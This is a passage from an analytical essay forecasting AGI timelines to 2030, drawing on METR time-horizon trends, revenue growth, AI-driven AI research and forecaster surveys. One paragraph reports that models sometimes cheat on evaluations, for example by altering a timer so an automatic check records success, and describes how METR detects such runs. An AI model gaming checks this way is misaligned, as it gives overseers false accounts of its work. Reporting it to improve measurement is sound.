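The annual chance of AGI can peak around 2030 even if AGI is unlikely to arrive by then. Aschenbrenner separates the most likely single year from the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. He thinks people can reasonably disagree about the median, depending on how hard they expect AGI to be, but that the most likely year should fall late in this decade. In the worked example with a sudden slowdown, the chance peaks in 2029 whether the range is six or twelve factors of ten, but the median is 2035 for six and 2051 for twelve.

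Todd's own probabilities cover three futures and assume that there is no major pause in AI development:

- **Fast (40%).** AI that can transform society arrives within the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027.
- **Medium (30%).** Such AI has not arrived by 2029, and progress starts to slow. Developers are close enough, however, to build an automated coder in the early 2030s. This is the AI Futures Project's term for a coding AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything might follow a year later, or take three to ten years. Todd dates this future to before 2036.
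- **Long and other outcomes (30%).** In the long version, AI becomes much better at clearly defined tasks but cannot handle vague projects that take months. It automates a good deal of work, but life otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

Todd says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". He also asks readers not to quote the exact numbers from a chart of how the probability of AGI builds up over time.

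Even if the split is right, it implies only a modest peak. If the fast future covers 2027 to 2029 and the medium one 2030 to 2035, the annual chance is about 16% in the first period and 11% in the second. Moving 25 percentage points from the fast future to the long one, which is within the variation Todd describes, changes those figures to 5% and 7%, so there is no peak before 2030. The calculation is rough, partly because the futures don't all use the same milestone. An automated coder in 2034 could count as the medium future even if AGI took several more years.

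Todd is more confident about the minimum, and thinks it is clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. In the worked example, a range of twelve factors of ten gives 16% for the fast years, but a range that starts at a hundredfold increase gives zero. So even his minimum depends on a judgement about how close today's systems are to AGI, which can't be derived from growth rates for compute.

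## What do trends in AI performance predict for 2030?

If recent trends continue, AI will complete well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person a month by 2028 or 2029, and tasks that take a year between 2029 and 2031. These projections extrapolate from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The measurements provide evidence about how close today's systems are to AGI that growth in compute alone does not. But they are a poor guide to ordinary work, where models still fail at much shorter tasks.

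### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That time indicates how hard the task is for people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do what takes a person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the result of each one. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

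P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which P is 50%), and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80% on the same curve.

A 50% horizon reflects a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its odds on individual tasks can vary widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it had estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

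### The results so far

The table uses figures that the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who made the 2022 forecast of transformative AI, now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
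| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure frontier models accurately.

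On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a harder set of tasks, including more open-ended and much longer ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

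### How fast the horizon doubles

Estimates of the doubling time range from three and a half to seven months, mostly because analysts start their trend lines in different years. METR (2026) calculated the long-run figure when it enlarged its task set in January. The writer Dror Poleg tracks METR's later results file, which covers 26 models up to April 2026. An online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, covers only recent models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a different benchmark and uses AI models to estimate the human times.

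| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks, models since 2019 | 188 to 196 days (just over 6 months) |
| METR's tasks, models since 2023 | About 129 days |
| METR's tasks, models since 2024 | About 4 months |
| METR's tasks, models from 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 months |
| WeirdML, June 2023 to February 2026 | About 5 months |

There is good reason to prefer the recent data. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The older trend comes from a period when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, and they have since found a faster method.

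Part of the boost from reinforcement learning may have been a one-time gain. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power. 80,000 Hours says that it now uses most of that compute and can therefore grow only as fast as the total. The four-month doubling comes from the years when reinforcement learning's share of compute was rising.

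Measuring tasks by how long they take humans could also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

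The acceleration since 2024 is probably real, at least on tasks of this kind, and not a result of this easy stretch. Models crossed most of the stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, on the harder part of the scale, the horizon doubled every three and a half months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, about 5 hours, gives a doubling time just under five months.

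### Extending the trend

The best models had an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after 23 months, in April 2028. The table gives dates for other task lengths and doubling times.

| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
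|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | August 2027 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 | Late 2031 |

The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on small errors in the starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which would bring the dates forward by only six weeks to three months. By the end of 2030, the horizon would reach about 21 working years if it doubles every four months, but only about four working months if it doubles every seven.

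The doubling time could also change. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2028, when growth in compute is likely to be slowing, and every seven months after that. Models would still be able to do month-long tasks in April 2028, but year-long tasks would be delayed from mid-2029 to the end of that year. A longer doubling time from 2027 would delay both. 80,000 Hours also mentions that growth could speed up, because a model able to do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills that year-long tasks require.

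A year-long task on METR's scale must be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Few people have done a year-long software task alone from a fixed specification, so it is unclear what METR would test or which people it would time.

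### How much the long measurements can bear

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens a model's time horizon about fivefold. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the same curve gives about 70 minutes at 90% success and 4 minutes at 99%. The last figure is only illustrative, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. But a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring more reliability delays when models reach a given horizon but doesn't change how fast horizons grow.

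METR's test has few long tasks, and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Cotra adds that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses. Because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could barely set an upper limit on its ability, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are more than 14 months apart. By comparison, correcting a statistical mistake in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to a technical note from METR (2026). Even a 20% cut moves the forecast dates by only five or six weeks.

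Models also cheat. A model asked to make a program run faster might instead alter the timer, and the automatic check would record a success. METR searches the runs for such behaviour with keywords and language models, and human reviewers rescore the suspicious ones. Any cheating they miss makes the horizon look longer. The effect is largest for the longest horizons, because those estimates depend on only a handful of tasks.

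### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that a model doing METR's tasks never has to work or compete with anyone else, seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR itself has described most of the ways its tasks differ from real work, and reports that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

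The people METR times are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Naam cites estimates that a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a month-long benchmark task could take an expert as little as two or three days.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them.

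Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Google's figure is about 9 minutes. He estimates that the benchmark trend implies task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing.

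A rough calculation reconciles OpenAI's rapid gains with Naam's pessimism. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That horizon doubled every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

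The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be just under 10. The 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's claim that real work is lagging further behind is therefore plausible for jobs that need high reliability, but much weaker for jobs where a 50% success rate is enough.

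Whether the gap grows matters more than its size today. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, which would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks from April 2028 to December 2029 if the doubling time is four months, or from late 2029 to mid-2032 if it is seven. METR has found similar rates of growth in other fields, from different starting levels, and 80,000 Hours notes the same for the messier tasks in METR's set. If that continues, AI's performance on messy work will be a few years behind its performance on the benchmark. But we can't use the benchmark trend to predict when AI will do messy work if progress there depends on checks that nobody can automate.

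METR has also compared what people and AI achieve for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models tried to improve an already well-optimised entry, with up to $10,000 per run, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was the cheaper option only below a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The human costs are uncertain, and the test predates the newest models, but it shows why a long time horizon doesn't guarantee good value in research.

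### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the scale even on the hardest tier, little more than a year after that tier was released. Similarly, in January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

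Forecasts have sometimes instead overestimated AI's practical usefulness. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI can by now complete software tasks that take people several months. Naam finds that this is more than 100 times the task length that AI companies see in their own work. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because *AI 2027* used task lengths from benchmarks and expected real tasks to be harder.

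A saturated benchmark can no longer show how fast AI is improving. Its successor is harder but often measures something different. Epoch AI has moved on to 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a computer can check, and by September it listed six as solved by AI. That count is worth tracking, though it can't be compared directly with the earlier FrontierMath scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score to get around this. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The overall order therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes.

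Naam describes a rule of thumb in which five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index would then rise 15 points a year if the horizon doubled every four months, or about 9 if it doubled every seven. From 166 in September 2026, the top score would reach about 230 at the faster rate or 200 at the slower one by the end of 2030. Whether the index's growth has accelerated again this year depends on which models are counted. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees a clear acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but concedes that public models alone could show steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

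No score on the index corresponds to AGI, because its benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers will pay for, including messy work that no benchmark covers. 80,000 Hours puts growth in frontier AI revenue at threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Revenue of about $100 billion a year in late 2026 would reach $10 trillion in late 2030 if it tripled every year, or in mid-2029 if it grew 5.5-fold a year. Todd thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI, in the sense of AI that does most remote work.

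The faster path is hard to believe. Revenue would have to rise from $1.8 trillion to $10 trillion in the path's final 12 months, so customers would have to spend another $8 trillion, or more than 7% of today's world output. Computing capacity has only roughly tripled each year, so revenue could grow 5.5-fold only if companies earned much more from each unit of compute or used a larger share of it to serve paying customers. Revenue that triples every year is easier to reconcile with the supply of chips, though it still assumes that demand keeps up.

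Revenue is also an imperfect sign of AI's ability. Price competition could keep revenue down even if AI matched people at nearly everything, because buyers would keep most of the benefit. Revenue could also grow very large without AGI if narrow but reliable tools spread through every industry. A sharp slowdown in revenue growth would be worth taking seriously, but it could mean that models had stopped improving, that rivals had cut prices, or that customers were slow to reorganise their work.

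## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

AI already speeds up AI research, and if the effect lasts, it could bring a transition forward by several years. It could also outweigh the slower growth in computing power expected after 2029. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI progress speeds up because AI does a growing share of the research. People use the term for very different things, according to a note from METR (2026). Some apply it whenever models help improve models, which has been happening for years. Others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for AI that builds its successor without people.

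### How the loop works

A developer uses its current model to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the way it trains models. The changes that work let the developer train a better model on the same chips. The better model takes on more of the research, or does it faster, so the next improvements arrive sooner. Better models also bring in more revenue, which the developer can spend on more chips, but this feedback loop is slower.

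Each round also uses up the easiest improvements, so later ones take more work. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up on its own only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and doubling the effort halves the time needed to find a given set of improvements. With a return of 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. With a return of 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With a return of one half, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing.

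### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and chips for experiments. That gives a return of about 1, which is the boundary.

AI does only part of the research today, so the condition they test has three factors:

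return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return is 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, which produces the next doubling of efficiency.

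The best available figure is lower, at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and the 9% comes from spreading that gain over the 16 points, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

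Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies their formula to the other estimates they list, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
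| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. Outsiders can't settle the question because the companies don't publish the training compute of recent models or how they divide research spending. In November, OpenAI released figures on how its pretraining had improved over time and urged other companies to do the same, according to TheZvi's *AI #196*. Data like these would narrow the range of estimates.

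Ramez Naam, who is much more sceptical, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a gap that large would mean AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to believe what engineers say about their own productivity.

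### The work AI can't yet speed up

Even very fast AI has a limited effect if it helps with only some of the work. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work four times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. If AI does that half twenty times as fast, the overall speedup rises to 1.9, and it can never pass 2 because people still do the other half at the old pace. If AI does 90% of the work twenty times as fast, the overall speedup is 6.9. Extending AI to more of the work therefore matters more than making it faster at what it already does.

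Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where the time people took to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes a fixed mix of work, while researchers can choose projects where AI helps most.

An experiment from July 2026 gives some idea of which work is left. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips.

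The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the research was poor, and the two papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They used less than half of their budget for running the model. AI reviewers criticised every draft, often for the same faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the design. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the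 same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. Developers also have stronger models now. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving a number that software can check, the agents' poor judgement would matter much less.

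### Experiments, chips and data

The number of chips available for experiments is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI made a laboratory's staff ten times as fast but the number of chips stayed the same, the staff would spend much of their time waiting for results. Better judgement about which experiments to run could reduce the wait, but attempts to measure how far thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

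Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has advanced very fast by combining skill with extreme persistence. METR's study of people speeding up the training of a small language model partly supports his view. The Decoder reports that the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An AI could try such ideas without tiring. But a failed proof uses only the compute spent on thinking, while a failed idea about training a large model may also use many chips that other experiments need.

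Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also use more compute. That may be why the estimated gains in the table are larger for frontier models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once compute stopped growing, so the loop couldn't continue through software improvements alone. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect.

The gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the rest. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, no agent can more than double its speed. Progress might then come in spurts, stopping when AI has exhausted one kind of improvement and resuming when a better model can make the next kind.

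### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) have reported other figures.

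| Company | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's research decisions beat those of people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity with its best internal model | About 12 times normal | The Indian Express |
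| OpenAI | Share of research compute used by internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on agents | From near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Willison |

Most of these figures measure activity. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many useful improvements, and higher spending on agents shows only that researchers find them worth using.

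Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Naam points out that the same chart shows no research that Claude completed with full autonomy. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people direct it. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

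Both companies have a stake in these figures, as they do in their leaders' forecasts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, and evidence of rapid progress also supports its case for slowing the whole industry.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most independent evidence comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

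The finding weakens Naam's argument that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. He made it in September, without data on the unreleased models that METR's report covers. His argument about diminishing returns still holds, because a doubling in speed could be a one-time gain. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress costs more research money than the last.

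Capability probably grew less than staff productivity because it also depends on training compute. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, research, which supplied the other half, would have to go 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. By the formula for partial automation, research would go 2.8 times as fast if about 70% of the work were sped up twelvefold. The 70% is only a rough guide, because the twelvefold figure comes partly from informal staff polls and some of the acceleration has other causes.

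The report warrants caution. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. According to TheZvi, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

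METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so the investigation doesn't seem to have been a favour to the company.

### The AI Futures model

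The AI Futures Project simulates the loop to forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones. Its model tracks effective compute, which grows with the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI. The first milestone is the automated coder. AI then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste, until it matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and finally reaches superintelligence.

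The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years of work to one. A simple extrapolation from METR's figure of about three hours in May 2026 puts the automated coder five years away under the old assumptions and just over three under the new ones. These changes are the main reason the group's forecasts moved earlier.

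In a later update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. It added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

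In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated it, reaching an automated coder takes 33 months. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it takes 13 months.

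All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I don't think the agreement adds much, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and one of them had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his. The estimated trend in uplift also relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

The forecasting model now also includes the time needed to train a new AI model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes a very fast rise to superintelligence less likely. The forecasts assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, so any pause or regulation would delay the predicted milestones.

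### How much earlier a transition could come

Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to TheZvi. More tentatively, a September 2026 paper mentions extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, Exame reported. The paper is by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Both projections rest on trends over short periods, and the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

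AI research doesn't have to be fully automated to offset slower growth in computing power. In the earlier example, compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year until growth in compute drops to 1.56-fold. Algorithmic progress would then have to be about 1.6 times as fast to make up the difference. If it stayed 2.8 times as fast, as the METR figures suggest for Anthropic, overall progress would still be 1.6 times the old pace, and advances that would once have taken six years would take less than four. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably make the gain smaller.

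Faster progress of this kind may not lead to AGI. In June, Marcus replied to Anthropic's figures in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, arguing that they showed only faster coding under human control and that AGI would need new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields where software can check the answers, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole economy. But they add that an AI built to do well on benchmarks might discover a far more efficient way to learn, which could spread the gains to other kinds of work.

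## What do forecasters say about 2030, and how accurate have they been?

Most forecasters expect AGI after 2030, and the best-known forecasts range from the early 2030s to 2050. Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2022, especially on benchmarks. These errors are a reason to doubt the latest dates, but they don't show that the earliest ones are right.

### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's latest answers on AGI. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its newest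 results. The Metaculus figures, which combine the predictions of the site's users, come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The last three rows give Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasts for the automated coder rather than AGI, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date and sample | What has to arrive | Condition | Chance by about 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
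| Expert panel | April–May 2026, AI experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Not published (25% by 2039) | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | Not published | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024, 1,580 researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 10% to 25% (2023 survey) | 2042 |
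| Metaculus | February 2026, nearly 2,000 responses | AI that passes a four-part test, including robotics | None | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 90% by April 2030 | November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | The same | 60% by January 2030 | January 2029 |
| Eli Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | The same | 50% by January 2030 | January 2030 |

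The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which would put the unconditional median in the late 2050s. A 20% chance by 2039 implies a small chance by 2030.

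In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 25% by the early 2030s, so the figure for 2030 lies between the two. The median date has since moved five years earlier, so the chance by 2030 would probably be higher now.

Some smaller groups are more confident that AGI is near. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% of the sample thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must either expect that breakthrough within five years or have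 answered inconsistently. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, and it used a less demanding definition of AGI than the Institute's panel did.

### Why the dates differ

The forecasts are about different events. The Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so a single occupation that AI can't master would delay AGI. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers at one company. Lifland's forecast of 2030 and the panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore both be right.

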